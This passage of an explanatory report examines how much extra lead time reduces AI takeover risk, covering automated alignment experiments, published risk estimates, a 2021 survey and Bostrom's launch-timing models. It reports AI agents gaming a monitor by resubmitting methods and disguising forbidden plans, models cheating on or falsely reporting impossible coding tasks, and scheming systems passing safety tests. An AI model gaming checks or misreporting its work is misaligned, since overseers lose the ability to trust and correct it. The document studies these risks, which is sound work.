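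If alignment takes three times as long (three or eighteen months), the effect reverses. If takeoff length and the time alignment takes are unrelated, alignment has a 25% chance of success, because it succeeds only when takeoff lasts twelve months and alignment takes three. If they are perfectly correlated, it never succeeds. So the correlation makes people more confident in the outcome they already expected.

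The researcher mostly agreed, but gave a reason why very fast takeoff might instead go with hard alignment, which would be the worst combination for a fixed 5% share. Perhaps intelligence has a simple core that somebody could discover largely by thinking about it.

### What AI alignment researchers achieved in 2026

By 2026, AI systems could do one kind of alignment research with almost no human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks.

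For each kind, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

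Several rules made it harder to win by cheating. The agents never saw the questions in the tests, and they could not train the small model to copy a better one. The score was a geometric mean, so uneven progress lowered it. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and 10% on a third would score 40%, and one that made no progress on the third would score zero. Any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions was disqualified.

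The agents improved the scores on all ten problems, and the leading method on each problem also improved the score on a test the agents didn't know about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all the conversations run by Petri, a tool that tests models in realistic situations designed to provoke misconduct.

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, giving each person up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from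 made no difference to their results.

This comparison gives the agents an advantage. The humans had to submit an idea without trying it out, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. The human researchers also may not have been as good as the best at frontier companies. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply through many methods than that they have better ideas. The agents' ideas were often quite similar. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

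A smaller experiment came closer to the chain of successors in the second stage. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of a more capable model, Opus 4.8, before it had gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on the Petri tests to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable, scoring 158 against Sonnet 5's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. The early version had also received some alignment training already, and success was measured only on the ten chosen problems.

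In all of this work, the agents had good feedback because someone had already identified each problem and built tests for it. They could work to improve a score, as capability researchers do. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the change to "well-characterized" failures describes the result more accurately. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker supervisor, and they too could send each idea to a server and get back a score.

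Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on harder problems, because some failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days. With half-hour training runs, the agents could try about 150 methods in two days. If each trial took three days and five ran at a time, testing the same 150 would take three months. The 18 days in the researcher's calculation would allow only six rounds of such trials, however fast the agents could think. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

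Measuring how much research AI systems lead doesn't settle this either. Anthropic attributed 12% of research computing power to AI-led work, but that share could double because agents got better at tuning training runs, without getting any better at judging whether a model is safe.

### Work that nobody can score

The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the case against relying on the 2026 results. It argues that AIs doing the research could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong assessment of a new model's safety even if none of them were scheming. Somebody eventually has to estimate the chance that the next model is scheming, but no experiment can measure this directly, because the only decisive test is to give the model real power and see what it does.

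Researchers must instead use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on models trained to misbehave, and judge how well it applies to the real case. Experts can get such judgements wrong for a long time. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, researchers might discover their mistake only after a company has deployed the model.

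Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI researchers to be harder to catch than those of humans. Training rewards AI systems for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones those judges miss. AI systems can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals its purpose, so the model can tell it is being tested. Human reviewers would also have far more work to check.

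Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 40% beforehand, an honest model always passes, and each paper has a 50% chance of mistakenly clearing a scheming model. If the ten papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to less than 0.1%. If the shared theory makes them all right or all wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one paper, and the chance is still 25%. AIs that do research and have the same training are likely to share assumptions, so a hundred thousand of them may provide much less independent evidence than you'd expect from their number.

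Current models sometimes misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Alignment research includes questions that may have no answer within the time available, and an AI working on them could misreport its results in the same way.

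The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues cheated much less often. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, an agent copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the paper reported as its result. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a monitor could check their code against the rules they were given. A monitor has no equivalent rule for catching a poor judgement about whether ten papers rest on the same mistake.

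The UK AI Security Institute has also looked for deliberate sabotage. It tested three earlier Claude models in a realistic simulation of an AI company's research environment and found no sabotage. The models couldn't reliably distinguish its copies of real tasks from the originals, but they could sometimes recognise the scenarios designed to test safety. A more sophisticated model might also sabotage research only when it was confident of success. The result makes scheming in those three models less likely, but it is weak evidence about the systems that would take over at handoff, and it doesn't show how often models make honest mistakes.

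Tests of the agents could provide more direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the human researchers'. They also propose using questions that only specialists can answer and measuring how well non-specialists judge the agents' work. These tests would help show whether 100,000 AI researchers bring the problem closer to a solution or mostly produce papers that their overseers find convincing.

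## Estimates of takeover risk at different lead times

To estimate how much lead time reduces takeover risk, researchers usually compare whole plans for handling advanced AI. Each estimate is one person's judgement, and the plans differ in much more than lead time.

### Greenblatt's five plans

The best-known estimates come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations, ordered by how much political will there is to address the risk.

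Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely enough to gain about ten years, invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then hands off to AI systems in a quick and possibly makeshift way.

Under Plan D, the leaders do little, but a small team inside the company has some computing power. The team tries to get useful safety research out of the AI systems and to prepare a plausibly safe handoff. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will for one of the other plans.

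Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He still concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Working on the safest plan can be a poor use of someone's time if they can do little to bring it about.

### The estimates in AI 2040

Greenblatt also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), which uses the same letters for somewhat different plans. Its Plan A is the agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen its own lead. Under Plan C, the leading company slows down voluntarily, and under Plan C+, domestic regulation slows development instead. Under Plan D, companies race at almost full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety.

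Another of the authors, Eli Lifland, estimated the chance of avoiding takeover under each plan, assuming that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports these estimates and some by Lifland's co-authors. Lifland measured time as the length of takeoff, from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over. Takeoff lasts about a year under Plan D, so the time another plan gains is roughly the length of its takeoff minus a year.

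Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed Plan A in a July 2026 podcast. According to the episode summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens.

| Author and date | Plan | Time | Takeover risk | What else the plan assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | A | About 10 years of lead time | 7% | International cooperation and heavy investment in safety |
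| Greenblatt, 2025 | E | No lead time used for safety | 75% | Almost no dedicated safety effort |
| Lifland, 2026 | A | 6-year takeoff | 28% | Verified deal with China, with AI research made public |
| Lifland, 2026 | B | 2- to 3-year takeoff | 50% | Sabotage of China's AI programme |
| Lifland, 2026 | C+ | 1.5-year takeoff | 55% | Domestic regulation and measures such as export controls |
| Lifland, 2026 | C | 1.1-year takeoff | 60% | Voluntary slowdown by the leading company |
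| Lifland, 2026 | D | 1-year takeoff | 75% | Race, with at least 1% of resources on safety |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | A | About a decade | 15% (total catastrophe) | The deal goes ahead |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | C | A few months' slowdown | 70% | As in Lifland's Plan C |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | D | No slowdown | 90% | As in Lifland's Plan D |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | C | A few months' slowdown | 20% | As in Lifland's Plan C |
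| Greenblatt, 2026 | D | No slowdown | 45% | As in Lifland's Plan D |

Lifland wrote that he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. His figures for Plan C show how rough the numbers are. His median in the comparison of plans implies a 60% risk, but he put the risk at about 50% for the version of Plan C in the scenario.

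The authors disagree most about the plans with little extra time. For Plan C, their estimates range from Greenblatt's 20% to the 70% given by Kokotajlo and lead author Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean's estimate is close to 50% and Brendan Halstead's is close to a third. For Plan A, the estimates range only from 19% to 30%, so the authors disagree about how much Plan A would reduce the risk mostly because they disagree about how dangerous the race is. Someone who puts takeover risk in a race at 90% expects Plan A to reduce it by at least 60 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 45% expects a reduction of at most 26.

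Kokotajlo's 15% and Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of 7% are both below that range of 19% to 30%. One possible reason is that Lifland's comparison includes failed attempts at Plan A. If the risk is 15% when the deal holds and 90% (Kokotajlo's figure for Plan D) when it collapses into a race, a one in five chance of collapse would raise the total risk to 30%.

Kokotajlo's better-known estimate is 70%, which he gave on a 2025 podcast, according to Ewald's *AI-2027* (2025). On the same podcast, the writer Scott Alexander gave 20%. Neither estimate belongs in the table, because each is an average over every lead time its author thinks possible. Kokotajlo repeated the 70% in a 2026 interview. According to TIMEWELL, the Japanese consultancy where Hamamoto works, Kokotajlo meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, with extinction as only one possibility. If "total catastrophe"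 in the 15% figure means something narrower, comparing it with the 70% exaggerates how much Kokotajlo expects Plan A to help.

### People who expect failure even with years of lead time

Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough if humans did all the research. He thinks success is plausible if, within that decade, researchers build AI systems that match human experts and are honestly trying to help. These systems would also need to work in huge numbers at about 100 times human speed. His low figure for Plan A therefore depends on getting trustworthy AI researchers partway through the decade. Overall, he thinks people won't solve the problem in time, because he doesn't expect Plan A to happen.

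Some supporters of a complete shutdown are more pessimistic. In an online debate with a supporter of Plan A, one of them summarised the sceptics' view that any AI able to do the hard parts of safety research will already be too dangerous to trust. If that is right, a slower takeoff gives people more time with AIs they can't safely use for that research. These supporters would rather stop AI development for decades and then resume much more carefully, perhaps after finding ways to make humans more intelligent.

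Hardly any of these pessimists appear to have published a risk for each length of delay. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, without specifying a lead time. Anyone who gives Greenblatt's Plan A a 10% chance and accepts his 7% risk under it can't put the total risk above about 91%. So someone who estimates 99% must believe either that a long delay is extremely unlikely or that it would barely help.

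Lifland's comparison, the best-known set of estimates, has no risk figure for an indefinite halt, the longest delay that anyone has proposed. *AI 2040* calls this option Plan S. According to Hamamoto, the authors think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect even a well-run halt to collapse within a decade or so.

### Why the difference between two plans is not the effect of time

Lifland estimates that takeover risk is 15 percentage points lower under Plan C than under Plan D, although takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer. Plan C+ extends takeoff by almost five more months but lowers the risk by only another 5 points. The extra time therefore probably doesn't explain all of the reduction.

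Diminishing returns could explain some of that, and the lengths are only approximate. But a company that slows down while its rivals catch up probably has leaders who take the danger seriously. They would also be more likely to listen to their safety team, spend more on its work and withdraw a model that fails a test, so the 15 points include the benefit of having such leaders.

The amount of research differs even more between Plans A and D. According to Hamamoto, Plan D includes 200 researcher-years of safety work, and Plan A includes one million. Safety researchers under Plan A also get 200,000 times as much computing power. But takeoff is only six times as long under Plan A. If the researchers under Plan D had six years instead of one, they would do 1,200 researcher-years of work, or 0.12% of the Plan A total.

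Completing a million researcher-years of work in six years would take about 167,000 researchers working throughout. The 2025 count found about 600 people in technical AI safety. Plan A in this comparison therefore involves far more researchers as well as a delay.

The formula for research progress used earlier, *N*^λ × *T*, gives a rough idea of how much of the benefit could come from time. Lifland's estimates put the risk 47 points lower under Plan A than under Plan D. Suppose that more research explains all of this, and that every doubling of progress reduces the risk by the same number of points. The split then depends on the duplication exponent λ:

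| Value of λ | Points from six times as much time | Points from more researchers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 20 |

Time accounts for most of the 47 points only if extra researchers add very little, as with the average of 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found in other fields. Its share would be larger if alignment needs a lot of serial time, and smaller if some of the points come from inspections or from making AI research public, as *AI 2040* predicts.

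In role-playing exercises run by the AI Futures Project, extra time without the rest of Plan A did not always prevent an AI takeover. Kokotajlo told the podcast that the group had run about 100 exercises, around ten of which began with the United States and China informally agreeing to something like Plan A. These went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the players restricted computing power without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the systems couldn't do much alignment research themselves, so years passed with little progress. A new US administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over.

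The person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned, so these exercises show what the participants expect rather than what would happen. They also show that people who favour a long delay can easily imagine wasting the extra time.

These numbers also don't isolate the effect of extra lead time. An estimate of the risk *given* ten years of lead time describes worlds where people manage to get ten years. Those worlds probably have more cautious governments and companies, which would make them safer even with a short lead.

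Comparing average risk at different lead times can greatly overstate the effect of extra time. Suppose, for illustration, that careful developers face a 20% risk with one month of lead time and 10% with ten years, while careless developers face 80% and 70%. The extra time removes 10 percentage points in both cases. Now suppose that developers are careful in 90% of the worlds with ten years but only 10% of those with one month. The average risk is then 16% with ten years and 74% with one month. Someone comparing these averages would conclude that the extra time removes 58 points, almost six times its true effect.

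The bias can also make delay look less useful than it is. Governments are most likely to agree on a long delay after AI systems have misbehaved badly in public, and such incidents are more common if alignment is hard, so worlds with long delays may have harder alignment problems. Greenblatt orders his plans by political will, so the bias towards overstating the effect of time is probably larger in his figures. Lifland avoids part of the problem by assuming that each plan starts in early 2029, but he still varies the budget and the quality of the work along with the time.

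The estimates can still help a government choose between whole plans. If Lifland is right, a government that could switch from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by 47 percentage points, whichever differences between the plans caused the reduction. But it couldn't expect the same reduction if it copied only Plan A's delay.

### What a clean estimate would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of time, a forecaster would have to describe one developer in one situation and change only its lead time. The forecaster would hold constant the number of alignment researchers, their computing power, how well they choose problems, the company's security, its leaders' attitude and the difficulty of alignment, or at least the range of possible difficulties.

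A suitable question might be: "A company has 200 good alignment researchers and gives them 5% of its computing power. It has just built AI that can automate AI research, and no rival can steal it. What is the risk of takeover if the company can wait one month, one year, three years or ten years before it builds anything more capable?" Anyone asking this would also have to specify whether the capability researchers move to alignment during the wait.

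The same person should estimate the risk at every lead time. If one person estimated it for a short lead and another for a long one, the disagreement between the two people could be much larger than the effect of the extra time. Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's estimates for Plan C alone differ by 50 points, more than the 47 points between Lifland's estimates for Plans A and D.

In the online debate about a shutdown, the supporter of Plan A said the key question was how the likelihood of alignment success changes with the years of lead time spent during takeoff. The supporter and some colleagues were trying to survey the thinkers they most respected, and the supporter expected the likelihood to rise substantially if lead time increased from none to years or decades. No results appear to have been published. Any results would come from people whose judgement the organisers already trusted, so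 the average would be weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

### The 2021 survey on too little safety research

An older survey came closer to holding everything else fixed, though it varied the amount of research instead of the lead time. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and several research institutes. Forty-four people replied.

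In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) first asked respondents how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research. They were to compare the real world with one that differed only in making a huge research effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working for 200 subjective years before anyone builds AGI. That comes to two million researcher-years, twice the total in Lifland's Plan A.

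The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The answers that Bensinger published alongside respondents' comments ranged from 1.9% to 98%. Because the question compares two worlds, a respondent who answered 20% thought an enormous research effort would remove about 20 points of risk. The answers aren't estimates of the total risk from AI, and "drastically worse" outcomes include more than takeover.

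His second question was about the chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%. One respondent explained the difference between answers to the two questions by saying that developers might not follow the research's recommendations. Another answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, and thought that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

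Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents who were safety researchers at those organisations, 11 (58%) did. He suspected both that views had changed since 2017 and that his prediction had been too confident.

Only 38% of the people Bensinger contacted replied, and those who worried most may have been more willing to answer. Some may also have adjusted their answers because they knew Bensinger thought the risk was high. A commenter on his post compared the results with a long list of other estimates from the period and found the survey's numbers notably higher. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it records what specialists believed in 2021 and is a poor guide to the risk now.

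Several respondents struggled to imagine more research with nothing else changed. One pointed out that a world making a tremendous effort on technical safety would probably also put far more effort into governance and ethics, and didn't know how to account for this. Another thought that a civilisation willing to pause everything for such a research project would have enough slack to remove most of the risk.

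A third respondent's answer depended on who would use the research. The respondent put the risk from too little research at 15% if the 10,000 researchers handed a blueprint to a separate group of developers, who might ignore it. The figure rose to about 30% if the researchers spent the 200 years building the first AGI themselves, which means the same two million researcher-years would remove about twice as much risk.

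## Models that trade a longer wait against its costs

The simplest model of a delay assumes that takeover risk falls by the same proportion every year. If the risk is P₀ at the start, then after *t* years of waiting it is:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−kt)

Here *k* is the yearly rate of decline. With *k* at 5%, about a twentieth of the remaining risk disappears each year. If the risk starts at 50%, a three-year delay could achieve almost nothing or remove most of the danger:

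| *k* | Risk after three years | Time for the risk to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.5% | 69 years |
| 5% | 43% | 14 years |
| 10% | 37% | 7 years |
| 50% | 11% | 1.4 years |

Someone who claims that three years would halve the risk is therefore claiming that *k* is about 23%.

The formula overstates the benefit of long delays because it lets the risk fall to zero. Perhaps 20 of the 50 percentage points of risk come from developers who would ignore a good alignment method even if they had one. If research reduces only the other 30 points, at 50% a year, the risk after three years is 27% instead of 11%, and it never falls below 20%.

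Uncertainty about *k* makes the early years of a delay more valuable than the later ones. If *k* is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the expected risk falls from 50% to 30% in the first three years, but only to 23% after ten. If research works quickly, most of the benefit comes early, and if it works slowly, seven more years add little.

### Evidence about the rate

Nobody has measured *k* for takeover risk, but some forecasts imply a value. Eli Lifland (elifland 2022, *Forecasting thread*) pointed out that surveys had asked how likely an AI catastrophe was and when advanced AI would arrive, but apparently never how the first answer depended on the second. One forecaster put the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) at 60% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, and at 50% if it arrives between 2040 and 2060. Between the midpoints of those periods,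 the risk falls by about 0.8% a year.

That forecast is about AI arriving later for any reason, and companies might still divide their effort much as they do now. A deliberate delay in which capability researchers move to alignment should reduce the risk faster. Lifland's 2026 estimates for a race and for Plan A would imply a *k* of about 20% if the longer takeoff explained the whole difference between them. But in the previous section's rough split, time accounts for only 10 to 27 of the 47 points, which makes *k* about 3% to 9%. The earlier illustration with logarithmic returns implies a similar rate, between 3% and 4.5% a year over the three extra years.

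The AI agents' quick progress in experiments on ten known alignment failures would imply an enormous *k* if those failures were the whole danger, but they don't include well-hidden scheming. On present evidence, a *k* of a few per cent a year is easier to defend than 50%, at least as an average over a long delay.

### The cost in lives

Waiting also has downsides, and the largest may be the deaths of people whom a well-aligned superintelligence could have saved. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, builds a series of models around these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He notes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, about 186 million people would die during a three-year delay.

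Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development sometimes use.

His models take a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive now. They also assume a single launch, the moment when superintelligence goes into use. In these models, P is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This is narrower than takeover risk, because AI systems could seize control and leave people alive.

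He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy if (1 − P) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk P below 97%.

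That result depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would increase life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%.

### A rule for when to launch

If waiting makes the launch safer, people have to choose a date as well. A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows how. Imagine a woman who wants the best possible chance of living to see a successful launch. She has to survive the wait, and then the launch has to go well. If *m* is the yearly death rate, her chance is:

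e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t))

Another year of waiting reduces the first factor by a proportion *m*. It also reduces the risk by *k* × P, which increases the second factor by a proportion *k* × P / (1 − P). She should stop waiting when the loss equals the gain:

m = k × P / (1 − P), so P = m / (m + k)

If she has 40 years left on average, *m* is 1/40, or 2.5%. If the risk is 50% and *k* is 1%, waiting another year cuts the risk by half a percentage point. This raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%. But she has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, so she should prefer to launch at once.

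| *k* | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None |
| 5% | 33% | About 8 years |
| 10% | 20% | About 9 years |
| 50% | 5% | About 5 years |

The wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. If progress is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is fast, the launch becomes safe enough within a few years. With a starting risk of 50%, the rule leads to a wait of about three to nine years when *k* is between 3% and 9%, and never much more than nine years for any *k*.

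Bostrom's own model also counts the years that people live before the launch, which gives them slightly more reason to wait. The condition becomes P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + *k*), where m₀ is the death rate before launch and m₁ is the much lower rate afterwards. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
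|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this table, 50% means the risk halves every year, which corresponds to a *k* of about 69%. That explains most of the difference between his 3.9 years and the five years under the simplified rule.

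Using a death rate of 2.5% overstates the deaths during a short wait. With 170,000 deaths a day in a population of roughly 8 billion, about 0.8% of people die each year. This rate is lower because many people are young, and their chance of dying is low now but will increase as they age. At 0.8%, someone who expects *k* to be 1% should launch when the risk falls to 44% instead of 71%, so if the risk starts at 50%, she should wait rather than launch at once. The 2.5% rate is more reasonable for a wait of several decades.

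As a rough estimate, if the risk starts at 50%, a three-year delay has to lower it by about four percentage points to offset the deaths during that time if the death rate is 2.5%, but by only a little over one point if the rate is 0.8%. So a short delay can be worthwhile without greatly reducing the risk, even on a view that ignores future generations.

### How much the answer depends on values

Bostrom also varies how people value their future years. Some people care less about benefits the further away they are, and he represents this by discounting each later year by 3%. He also considers a version in which life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. A further version makes each additional year of life worth less than the one before, since few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. With a starting risk of 50%, the best waiting times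 are:

| How people value later years | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% removed a year | 50% removed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount, later life twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

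If research removes half of the risk each year, differences in how people value the distant future barely affect how long they should wait. If it removes 1% a year, those differences determine whether they should launch immediately or wait almost three decades. People who agree that alignment research is slow can therefore still disagree about whether to delay.

The best wait also depends on a person's age. Under the simplified rule with *k* at 10%, if the risk starts at 50%, someone with ten years left to live should accept it immediately, while someone with 60 years left should wait more than twelve years, until the risk is 14%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the best wait.

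### Why a short pause late may beat a long one early

In the models described so far, safety research works equally well every year. Bostrom's model has two phases: the years before anyone has a system they could launch, and a deliberate pause once they have one. In the first phase, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. In the second, they can test the real system and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their research. He expects safety progress to be fastest at the start of the second phase, then to slow down as researchers run out of easy improvements.

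In one of his scenarios, the pause has four stages. The last column shows what would happen to a risk of 50%:

| Stage of the pause | Length | Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First work on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Fundamental research | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

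The first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk almost in half, and the next five years remove only six more percentage points. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. It is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

An early pause, before the system exists, would reduce the risk much more slowly than a late one. If researchers remove 5% of the risk each year during the early pause, they would need more than twelve years to reduce it as much as they could in the first 1.3 years of the late pause. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 780 million people would die during the early pause and about 80 million during those 1.3 years.

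Bostrom then supposes that people can also speed up the arrival of the dangerous system. In one scenario, the system would normally take ten more years to arrive, and research in the meantime would remove 5% of the risk each year. If the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to skip the ten years and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26%, compared with about 16% if people let the ten years pass and then paused for the same 1.3 years. The faster plan is still better because fewer people die before the launch.

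This result depends on researchers needing the dangerous system for their work and being able to use the pause equally well no matter how little they have prepared. If they would have spent the ten years building tests for scheming, skipping those years could leave them with a dangerous system and few good ways to study it.

The model also assumes that developers can keep the finished system unused without extra danger. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous at this stage, for example because nearly finished AI systems make it easier to build biological weapons. If the death rate doubles, the best pause for a starting risk of 80% falls from 6.3 years to 2.6, while for 50% it stays at 1.3 years. If a medical breakthrough instead gave people the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause for a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3.

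### Letting safety tests decide

A developer won't know whether a finished system carries a 5% risk or an 80% risk. A further version of the model represents this uncertainty with seven equally likely starting risks, from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and use the results to decide whether to launch or keep working, instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

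With the four stages in the table above, testing increases the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If research in the third stage removes 10% of the risk each year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and increases the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both cases, by 3% to 4% on Bostrom's measure, because safer systems launch sooner and more dangerous ones later. At the original 5% rate, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that started with a true risk of 1%, and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%.

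Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. The tests also have to reveal the danger. In the model, researchers can learn from each result because a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. A scheming system that recognises the tests might pass every one, and its good results could lead developers to launch it early.

### Counting extinction instead of individual deaths

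Earlier models compared the danger of launching AI with other threats to humanity as a whole. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder, in which humanity faces some background risk of extinction every year from causes such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. An aligned superintelligence would end that risk, and a misaligned one would cause extinction. The only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives.

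The best moment to launch follows the same rule as before, P = *m* / (*m* + *k*), but *m* is now the yearly risk of extinction instead of the yearly risk that an individual dies. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, waits are much longer:

| *k* | Wait from a 50% risk, counting individual deaths (*m* = 2.5%) | Wait from a 50% risk, counting only extinction (*m* = 0.1%) | Risk at launch, counting only extinction |
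|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years | 9% |
| 5% | 8 years | 65 years | 2% |
| 10% | 9 years | 39 years | 1% |
| 50% | 5 years | 11 years | 0.2% |

Every wait in the extinction column is longer than every wait in the other column. So a person who wants to delay AI by decades and one who wants to launch it soon may agree about how fast alignment research reduces the risk.

Binder pointed out that a developer or government concerned with its own survival would accept more risk than is best for humanity. Suppose *k* is 10% and a government believes it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war. It would launch once the AI risk fell to 9%, but it would be better for humanity if it waited until the risk fell to 1%. If researchers published a safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8%, the government would launch immediately instead of waiting for a safer system. This is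 risk compensation again, and it could increase the total risk.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese asked a similar question about when superintelligence should arrive. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Using Toby Ord's estimates, he put the combined yearly existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003%. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

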